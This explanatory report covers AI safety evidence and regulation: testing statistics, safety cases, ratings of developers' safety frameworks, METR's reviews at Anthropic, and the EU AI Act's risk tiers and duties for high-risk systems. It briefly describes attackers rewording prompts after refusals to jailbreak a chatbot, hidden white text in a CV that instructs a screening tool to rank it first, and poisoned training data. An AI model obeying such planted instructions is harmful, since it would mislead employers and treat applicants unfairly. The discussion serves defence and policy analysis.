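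A regulator that accepted only the control argument could still approve Heron, on condition that the safeguards stay in place. The company would have to monitor the safeguards and report any failure, because the case for release would no longer hold if they stopped working.

### How many clean tests are enough

When a safety claim is about a rate, the amount of testing it needs can be calculated. Suppose testers give Heron n prompts, and each independently has the same unknown probability p of producing a dangerous answer. The chance that all n answers are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n answers are safe, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since a higher failure rate would very probably have produced at least one dangerous answer. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

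To show that Heron fails less than once in 10,000 prompts, the company needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000 in total. Someone must also judge all the answers, and if the grader misses half the dangerous ones, the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no recorded failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

Automated tests can run 30,000 prompts in an afternoon, which is enough to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 if none of them fail. But at ten million conversations a day, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean a thousand failures a day. Showing a rate below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

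The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but test prompts often aren't. Suppose the testers think of 300 ways to ask for something dangerous and have a program write 100 versions of each, for 30,000 prompts. If all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have effectively run only 300 trials, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%.

Deliberate misuse breaks the assumption more thoroughly. An attacker rewords the prompt after every refusal rather than drawing prompts at random from the testers' list, then reuses whatever works and perhaps posts it online. Heron may then fail almost every time for anyone who has read the post, even though its average failure rate in testing was tiny. So a long run of trials without a failure is good evidence about accidents in ordinary use but poor evidence about misuse. A more informative report on misuse would state how many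 hours skilled attackers needed, what they knew beforehand, and what they obtained.

### Borrowing from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues think that frontier developers use the term "safety case" but follow little of the method. In the work they reviewed, the argument mostly begins after the model is finished, and it is essentially that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. That argument would not be enough for an aircraft, which is safe to fly because engineers reduced the danger throughout its design. Test flights are only one part of the evidence.

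They would have developers start the case before training and maintain it until they withdraw the model. Developers would record, for example, whether they changed the training to limit knowledge of weapons, and whether managers considered the risks of a design whose reasoning people can't read. Otherwise the case may become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. Advocates of frontier safety cases cite the method's record in nuclear power and aviation, but this criticism implies that the record doesn't support them, because it comes from a different method with the same name.

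Some of this advice is practical now. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from training data shows promise against complex harms such as weapons development, although developers can't be sure of finding all of it in such large datasets. But developers often learn the effect of a training decision only by testing the finished model, so a safety case covering all of development would still rely heavily on final tests.

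Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, start from that difficulty. Traditional safety cases assume a fixed design and known ways it can fail, whereas developers discover a model's abilities after training it. Often there is no agreed right answer to measure against, so a developer can only argue that its system is no worse than whatever people used before. A company may also build its product on a model that a supplier can change without notice. If a start-up wrote a safety case in March for a travel assistant that runs on Heron's model, and Heron changed the model in April, the safety case could be out of date.

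Their remedy is a set of templates that classify claims, arguments and evidence, with patterns for recurring problems such as a model that changes after approval. They would also connect the safety case to live measurements, so that it is updated when the model is. A regulator could find the templates useful for comparing two developers' submissions and noticing missing evidence, though someone would still have to produce that evidence. But they demonstrate the method on a government system for evaluating tenders, which is very different from assessing a frontier model's biological weapons risk.

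### Scores for the developers' own frameworks

Frontier developers also publish safety frameworks, and laws in California and elsewhere have begun to rely on them. The EU's code of practice relies on them too, and adds a report on each model. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded a score, quotations and reasons for each company on every criterion.

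Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was not due to unsolved science. The gap was widest in governance (who decides and who checks), where the median company scored 20% but could have reached 75% by copying the best practices. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined would have scored only 39%, so companies may have to develop new methods to improve substantially.

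Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified. Several measured their own risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. Most wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, so a law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks could do little to make them take those steps.

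These scores have limits because the researchers judged companies' written commitments, which may be better or worse than their practice, and mainly checked whether a commitment existed, not whether it was good. The benchmark was also partly SaferAI's own work. Companies have since revised their frameworks, and Anthropic's August 2026 report lists new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. But the researchers found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

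### What an outside reviewer could establish at Anthropic

Several American bills would have the government license outside assessors. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 gives some idea of what such assessors could do. Much of that work concerns how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model and build protections for it.

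METR (2026) reviewed the written arguments in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research, but found that the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff that was too small and too crude, and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests. A regulator that checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed the problems with the report's evidence.

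Access to private documents let METR learn more than Anthropic had published. The public version of Anthropic's August report acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from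 future models.

Other reviews have drawn on much less evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. That October, Anthropic announced that it would give METR closer access, comparable to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions.

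The largest of these exercises led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

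The main published evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR considers the link between these scores and wider, real-world ability uncertain.

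Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

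METR also depended on Anthropic's goodwill, so although it could learn a great deal, it could investigate only the questions the company allowed. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, but it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

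A British parliamentary committee has since tried to see the rest. On 4 December 2026 White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give it the unredacted report, saying that the missing information could speed up other developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the report, but that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. Drug regulators already read manufacturing secrets that they don't publish, but a company that refuses to share those secrets can't sell its drug.

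## How the EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk

The EU AI Act requires only some AI companies to provide evidence of safety, depending on the intended use of their systems. It bans a small number of uses. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For some other systems, such as chatbots, companies mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act places almost no requirements on the rest. These four tiers can overlap, although the European Parliament draws them as a pyramid. For example, the provider of a high-risk system that talks to people must meet the high-risk requirements and also make sure people are told that they are dealing with AI.

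The amended Act, reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Both depend heavily on how a system is used. Face recognition software can sort a family's holiday photographs or pick a suspect out of a crowd, and the two programs may be almost identical. A law that regulated the technique would have to burden the family's photo software to cover the police software. It would also go out of date whenever researchers found a new technique.

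### The banned practices

Article 5 contains ten bans. Eight have applied since 2 February 2025, and the other two since 2 December 2026.

Two of the bans concern influence over people's behaviour. One forbids selling or using a system that relies on subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The other covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. So an AI-written advert that persuades someone to buy an extra pair of shoes is probably lawful.

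The Act also bans social scoring, where people are rated over time on their behaviour or personality and then treated badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. For example, a city would break this rule if it cut someone's housing benefit because she returned library books late. The rule applies to companies too. Another ban covers predictions that a particular person will commit a crime, if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. The police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on objective facts about a crime.

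Four bans deal mainly with biometric data, such as images of faces. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security camera footage. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use biometric data to deduce a person's race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.

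The fourth of these bans stops the police from identifying people in public places by matching their faces against a database as they pass. It has exceptions for finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, for preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and for locating suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. To use these exceptions, a country must pass a law that allows the practice, and a judge or independent authority must authorise each use. In an emergency, the police can start without authorisation if they apply for it within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results.

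The two newest bans come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026. They cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the regulation, the spread of "nudification" apps had made an explicit ban urgent. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoonish pictures or images that the person shown has explicitly agreed to. National law may allow investigators and people testing a system's safeguards to generate child sexual abuse material.

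A provider breaks these bans if it sells a system meant to produce such images. It also breaks them if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and users could foreseeably and repeatedly produce the images without significant technical changes. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to produce such images. Even if the company behind a general image generator intends nothing unlawful, it now needs safeguards that match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely. For that company, the bans amount to a safety requirement before release, and it will probably need red-teaming results to show that it complies.

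### Two routes into the high-risk tier

The first route depends on Annex I of the Act, which lists existing EU product safety laws. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, counts 20 of them, covering goods such as toys, radio equipment and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Act therefore relies on existing judgements about which products are dangerous.

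A component can count as a safety component because of its purpose or because of what happens when it fails. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save fuel, but it is still a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. AI that only schedules heating around a family's habits is not a safety component if the worst result of a fault is a cold house or a higher bill.

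The Omnibus tightened the definition so that a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or better performance do not count unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls the new test narrower. The change should reassure makers of smart appliances, but the gas appliance's fuel optimiser remains a safety component because its failure would be dangerous. The Omnibus also disregards outside assessments that a product needs only for reasons such as radio interference.

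The Omnibus gave machinery a larger concession by moving it to a part of Annex I that already included cars and aircraft, where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

Annex III provides the second route. It lists specific uses in eight areas:

- biometrics, including emotion recognition and identifying people at a distance
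- critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity
- education, including admissions, marking and the detection of cheating
- employment, from recruitment to the management of staff
- essential services, including public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency calls
- law enforcement, including lie detectors and assessments of whether someone will reoffend
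- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and elections.

A system used in one of these areas is high-risk only if its intended purpose matches a listed use. The Commission can add uses without new legislation, but only within the eight areas and only if they are at least as risky as those already listed. If AI causes serious harm in another area, the Parliament and the member states' governments would have to amend the Act to add that area.

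A company can't avoid the high-risk tier by having a person check the results. The European Commission points out that human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so adding it doesn't change what the system is for. A company also can't avoid the tier by splitting a product into parts that look harmless. If several AI systems together influence a decision about someone, the Commission treats them as one system, including when they are agents that pass work to each other.

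### The exemption for minor tasks

Some systems on the Annex III list do little that could hurt anyone. Article 6(3) exempts a system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
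- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the wording of a letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher who has begun to mark more harshly, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, perhaps by translating the documents that an official will read.

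The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. In EU data protection law, profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance their work performance, health or reliability. Most uses in Annex III involve judging individuals, so this exception greatly narrows the exemption.

Providers decide themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. Before release they must write down their assessment and register the system in an EU database, and they must give the assessment to an authority that asks for it. The Omnibus kept the registration but shortened the form. A provider still has to name the condition it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. The European Parliament and Council describe this as more proportionate. A rejected job applicant who searches the database could therefore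 learn that a company had claimed the exemption, but not the company's reasons.

### Transparency duties and the remainder

Article 50 imposes four main duties:

- Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial.
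- Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition on them or sort them into categories by biometric data.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

Piñeiro's *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (2026) reports that the Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026. The duties took effect less than two weeks later, though providers whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking output. None of the duties requires a company to show that its system is safe, so a chatbot that gives bad advice complies with Article 50 as long as its users know it is a chatbot.

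Systems outside the first three tiers face almost no obligations under the Act. As with every tier, companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus weakened this duty, which previously required companies to ensure a sufficient level of understanding as best they could. Other laws, such as those on data protection and defective products, apply regardless of tier.

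### Classifying five products

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* gives companies a checklist. Before starting it, a company needs to check the bans. It then asks whether its product is an AI system, what it intends the product for, whether Annex I or Annex III applies, and whether the exemption or a transitional rule applies. At the end, it needs to check the transparency duties.

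Suppose an employer buys a CV-screening tool that reads applications and ranks the candidates. It is an AI system because it infers a ranking from what it reads. No ban applies unless the tool does something prohibited, such as deducing applicants' race from their photographs. Annex I doesn't cover recruitment software, but Annex III lists tools for selecting job applicants. The exemption doesn't apply because ranking people by their personal data is profiling, so the tool is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. If the tool only copied names, dates and qualifications from each CV into a standard form, that would look like a narrow procedural task without profiling, and the provider could probably claim the exemption. But if the form feeds a second program that ranks the candidates, the two together are high-risk.

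An online shop's chatbot that tells customers where their parcels are falls under Article 50, so its provider must make sure that customers know it is AI and must mark the text it generates. The chatbot isn't a banned practice, a regulated product or a use listed in Annex III. If a bank used the same chatbot to question customers and judge whether they could repay a loan, it would be high-risk, because Annex III covers assessing people's creditworthiness.

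A spam filter that blocks a fixed list of addresses isn't an AI system under the Act, since it only follows rules that a person wrote. A filter that has learned from millions of emails what spam looks like is an AI system, but it doesn't appear in either annex, converse with anyone or generate content, so it falls in the lowest tier, which the Act leaves unregulated. If an employer retrained that filter to discard weak job applications from its inbox, it would become high-risk, even though the technique would be the same, because it would be selecting job applicants.

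**AI in a medical scanner.** A hospital scanner includes software that marks possible tumours for a radiologist. EU law treats such diagnostic software as a medical device and generally requires a notified body to assess it, so the software meets both conditions of the Annex I route. The exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply, because it covers only Annex III systems. Software that only booked appointments would normally be neither a medical device nor a safety component, so it would fall outside the high-risk tier. Software that adjusted the radiation dose to save electricity would still be high-risk, because a fault could injure a patient.

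**Emotion recognition at work.** The Act bans a call centre from using software to infer from its employees' voices whether they are bored or angry. If the call centre analysed its customers' voices instead, the ban would not apply, but the system would be high-risk under Annex III and the company would have to tell customers about it. An airline that monitored pilots for panic could rely on the ban's safety exception, though its system would also be high-risk. If the call centre analysed only what employees typed, the software would use no biometric data, so the ban probably would not apply, but the system could still be high-risk as a tool for monitoring workers.

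### How often the tier is unclear

These five products are fairly easy to classify because each does one thing. Companies have found it harder to classify their real products. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in businesses, working from drafts of the Act. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and couldn't settle the other 40%. The high-risk share of its sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission's impact assessment had expected 5 to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. Many of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety. The sample was not random, and the study predates the final wording of the exemption, so the figures don't show how many systems are unclear now, but they suggest that the boundary of the high-risk tier caused more doubt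 than its drafters expected.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. It then extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy.

About 140 pages of the draft guidelines cover Annex III alone, and they answer some questions that the Act leaves open. For example, a system that scores companies from their financial statements isn't high-risk, even if it also assesses an owner who backs the company's loan, because the loan mainly benefits the company. Examples like this should help firms with ordinary products. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. Providers will also still classify their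 own systems, and they have an obvious interest in choosing the lower tier. Authorities have time to prepare for that, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I.

### Tools without a single purpose

The general chatbot Heron fits this scheme badly. If an employer pastes fifty CVs into it and asks for a shortlist, Heron does the same job as the CV-screening tool, although its maker never designed it for recruitment.

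Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a product's intended purpose depends on how the provider presents it. If Heron's maker advertises it as suitable for every task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose, and Heron is high-risk. Excluding hiring in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows a manager using Heron to choose between candidates. The maker has to state the limits clearly in all its materials.

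This gives the maker a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses on paper, which costs far less than meeting the requirements. Customers may ignore the exclusion. Under Article 25, a business that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the duties of a provider. The employer with the fifty CVs might have to prove the safety of a system it didn't build and can't inspect. Many small firms won't realise they have this duty.

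The Omnibus partly addresses this. The original provider must now give the new one technical documentation, information about known weaknesses, and access for testing. But this duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Heron's maker could use the same exclusion to stay out of the high-risk tier and avoid helping the employer. The employer would then have to negotiate a contract to get the information.

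There is still a good case for judging systems by use, because the employer, unlike Heron's maker, can check whether the shortlists suit the job. This approach is much weaker against deliberate misuse, because no provider lists bomb-making or computer crime as an intended purpose. That is one reason the EU wrote separate rules for general-purpose models. The new bans on sexual images deal with misuse more directly, since they depend on what users can foreseeably make a system produce, whatever its provider says it is for.

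## What providers of high-risk systems must show before selling in the EU

A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the EU AI Act, so its provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements before the first sale. Suppose a company with 30 employees and annual sales of €4 million starts designing a CV-screening tool in early 2027. It plans to sell the tool from January 2028, a month after the rules for this kind of system take effect. By then the company has to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, set up a quality management system, assess its own compliance, sign a declaration and register the tool, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to sell.

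### Risks and tests

Article 9 requires a risk management system, a documented process that starts during development and continues for as long as the tool is in use. The company must list the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For a CV-screening tool, the obvious risk is discrimination. It might rank women lower because it learned from employers who had hired few of them. The company must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone outside the top ten without reading their applications.

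*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets the order for dealing with these risks. The company should first remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it can't remove, and finally give employers information and, where appropriate, training. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable". The article doesn't define that word or name anyone to apply it, so in practice the company decides which risks are acceptable.

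The company must test the tool before sale, against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Suppose it requires the tool to shortlist qualified women at no less than 90% of the rate for qualified men. It collects 4,000 applications from people whom experienced recruiters consider qualified, half of them women. The tool shortlists 78% of the men and 66% of the women. The ratio is 66/78, or about 85%, so it fails. The company discovers that the tool gives lower scores to people with gaps in employment, which more of the women have, and retrains it to ignore those gaps. On a fresh set of applications, the tool shortlists 77% of the men and 73% of the women, a ratio of about 95%, and passes.

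Because the company set the threshold beforehand, it couldn't pick one that the tool happened to meet. But the Act only requires thresholds to be appropriate to the tool's purpose. A competitor that chose 80%, a rule of thumb from US employment law, could have passed the version that failed here.

The company may also want to try the tool on real applicants. Under Article 60, it would need their informed consent and the approval of a national authority, although it doesn't need official approval to sell the tool in the EU. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company can go ahead with the trial, unless national law rules out tacit approval.

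### Data

Article 10 covers the data a provider uses to train a system, tune it and run the final tests. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) quotes the requirement that all three sets of data be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Davenport leads the group working on the matching technical standards.

Whether the data are representative depends on where customers will use the tool. Job applications to German banks may be a poor guide to applications to Portuguese hospitals. Even a large data set may include too few people from a small group to show whether the tool treats them fairly. If only 40 people in the test data have a disability and the tool shortlists 70% of them, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

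To check for bias against disabled people or ethnic minorities, the company needs to know who belongs to these groups, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. The Act allows its use where the check is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial or anonymised data, wouldn't be adequate. The company must limit access to the information, keep it from outsiders, delete it once the bias is corrected, and record why the information was needed. The Digital Omnibus on AI extended this permission to deployers and to providers of systems outside the high-risk tier.

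As evidence, the company prepares datasheets describing where its data came from and how the data were selected, labelled and cleaned. This is harder if it builds the tool on someone else's model. If it had used Heron's model, it could document the CVs it added but not the text Heron's maker trained the model on. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information, access and help the supplier will provide, and the Omnibus added a fine for breaking this duty. A company with 30 employees may still struggle to get good terms from a large model developer.

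### The file, the logs and the instructions

Article 11 requires the company to write a technical file demonstrating compliance before the tool goes on sale. *Annex IV* lists the file's minimum contents, which include the tool's purpose and version, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the tool optimises for, and the computing resources used to build it. The company must explain why its performance metrics are appropriate and report the tool's accuracy for particular groups. It must also include test logs and reports, dated and signed by whoever was responsible. If the tool later turns out to discriminate, an investigator can see what the company tested and who approved the results.

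The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones called small mid-caps, use a simplified form for the file. The company keeps the file for ten years after it puts the tool on the market, and hands it over only if an authority asks.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs of a recruitment tool, for example, might include when it ranked each application, which version was running and whether a recruiter overrode the result. Without these logs, nobody could work out why an applicant who complained two months later had been ranked 212th.

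Under Article 13, the company must give employers instructions that explain what the tool is for, how accurate it is, when it is likely to go wrong and how to oversee it. If the tool does worse on CVs that applicants have translated from another language, the company should say so in the instructions.

### Oversight, accuracy and security

Article 14 requires the company to design the tool so that recruiters can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its rankings, override them and stop the tool. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. The company might display the reasons for each ranking and make it easy to reopen a rejected application.

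These features may not change what recruiters do, because a recruiter with 500 applications uses the tool to avoid reading them all. The company could test its oversight measures by placing a few strong candidates near the bottom of the list and counting how many recruiters notice. The Act requires the technical file to include an assessment of the measures, but it doesn't specify this kind of experiment.

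The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the company must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions. But accuracy is hard to define for a hiring tool. If the company measures how often the tool agrees with past recruiters, a tool that copies their prejudices will score well. The company could instead measure how well people performed after they were hired, but it would have no such data on the applicants employers rejected.

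Robustness means that the tool copes with errors and unusual inputs, such as a scanned CV with a page missing. Cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks, such as hiding white text in a CV that instructs the tool to rank it first, or planting misleading examples in the training data. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, suggests keeping evidence such as documented error rates and reports of tests under difficult conditions. A checklist can confirm that a report exists, but it can't determine how good the result has to be. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

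### The quality management system

Articles 9 to 15 mostly concern the tool, but Article 17 requires the company itself to have written procedures for design, testing, data management, record-keeping and reporting serious incidents, and to assign responsibility for each. The evidence is the procedures and the records that staff create by following them. For instance, a procedure might forbid a release until someone outside the development team has signed the bias report, and an assessor could check each report for that signature.

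A company with 30 employees can't run the same system as a carmaker, so under the Omnibus the effort must be proportionate to the provider's size, though the tool must be just as safe. The Act previously let only microenterprises, with fewer than ten staff, meet parts of the duty in a simplified way. The European Parliament and Council extended this option to all small and medium-sized companies that have no partner or linked enterprises. Such a company with 30 employees would now qualify.

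### Who checks the evidence

For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside party, through a procedure called internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets Articles 9 to 15, and confirms that it developed the AI system as documented.

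In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, providers assess their own products under a procedure called internal control. This includes providers of software that helps a court interpret the law or helps the police assess whether someone will reoffend. According to Recital 125 of the Act, certifiers' role should be restricted, at least at first, because they had limited experience with AI outside regulated products.

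Biometric systems are the exception. Article 43 of the AI Act lets the provider of a biometric system in Annex III choose between internal control and a notified body, but only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, common specifications that the Commission can issue instead. Otherwise it must use a notified body. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place. The standards for most of these requirements do not exist yet, so a provider that applied today would need an outside assessment.

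An outside assessor reviews the provider's file and quality management system, can obtain the training and test data, and can run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. If the training data fall short, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, and renewing it requires a new assessment.

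If a product is already covered by its own safety law, the provider follows the procedure in that law. Software that marks possible tumours on a scan, for example, goes through the medical device procedure, and the assessor also checks it against Articles 9 to 15 and examines the quality management system. The manufacturer avoids a separate AI assessment, but the assessors must understand both fields. The Omnibus lets existing notified bodies assess AI for the time being if an authority has already checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

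Some product safety laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, manufacturers keep this option for products containing high-risk AI only if they have also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI. If a product falls under both a safety law and Annex III, the safety law's procedure applies.

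### Declaration, marking, registration and fines

Once the company is satisfied with its own assessment, it signs an EU declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for the tool's compliance. It adds the CE marking, in digital form if it supplies the tool digitally. It then registers itself and the tool in an EU database, with a copy of the declaration and the instructions. The instructions contain the accuracy figures, so a journalist or a rejected applicant can read the company's claims, but not the test reports behind them. The public cannot see most database entries for policing and migration.

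The company can then start selling. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, may demand the technical file, the data and sometimes the source code. They can order the company to fix or withdraw the tool. If Heron's maker sold a CV-screening tool built on its own model, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, would supervise the tool instead. The Omnibus lets this office inspect premises and charge companies that defy it up to 5% of their average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay.

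A provider that breaks the high-risk rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The company in this example, with sales of €4 million, could pay at most €120,000, while a company with sales of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. The Omnibus extended the lower limit to small mid-caps, so one with sales of €100 million now faces at most €3 million instead of €15 million. Giving an authority false information carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, with the same adjustment for smaller companies.

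### The missing standards

Articles 9 to 15 use vague words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently", which harmonised standards are supposed to turn into instructions that an engineer can follow. Using these standards is voluntary, but if a system complies with one, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They need evidence to challenge this "presumption of conformity". The European Commission confirms in its request for the standards that the presumption extends to Articles 9 to 15. A company that doesn't use the standards has to describe its own solutions in the technical file and be ready to defend them.

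Europe's recognised standards organisations write the standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard carries the presumption of conformity only once that reference is published. The Commission explained this procedure to the EU's Ombudsman, who was investigating whether the work on AI standards was transparent and inclusive.

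The inquiry matters because the drafting committees settle questions that legislators left open. For example, a standard that set the acceptable ratio between women's and men's shortlisting rates at 80% would affect hiring across the continent. Companies can usually spare more experts for committee work than charities can, but consumers do have some representation. The consumer group ANEC contributed to the first standard from the beginning, according to *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, a newsletter from the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC.

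The Commission originally asked for the standards by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. The organisations missed both dates. They approved the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in June 2026 and published it in July. The Commission then published a reference to the standard, which became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The rules on Annex III systems were originally due to start more than two months earlier.

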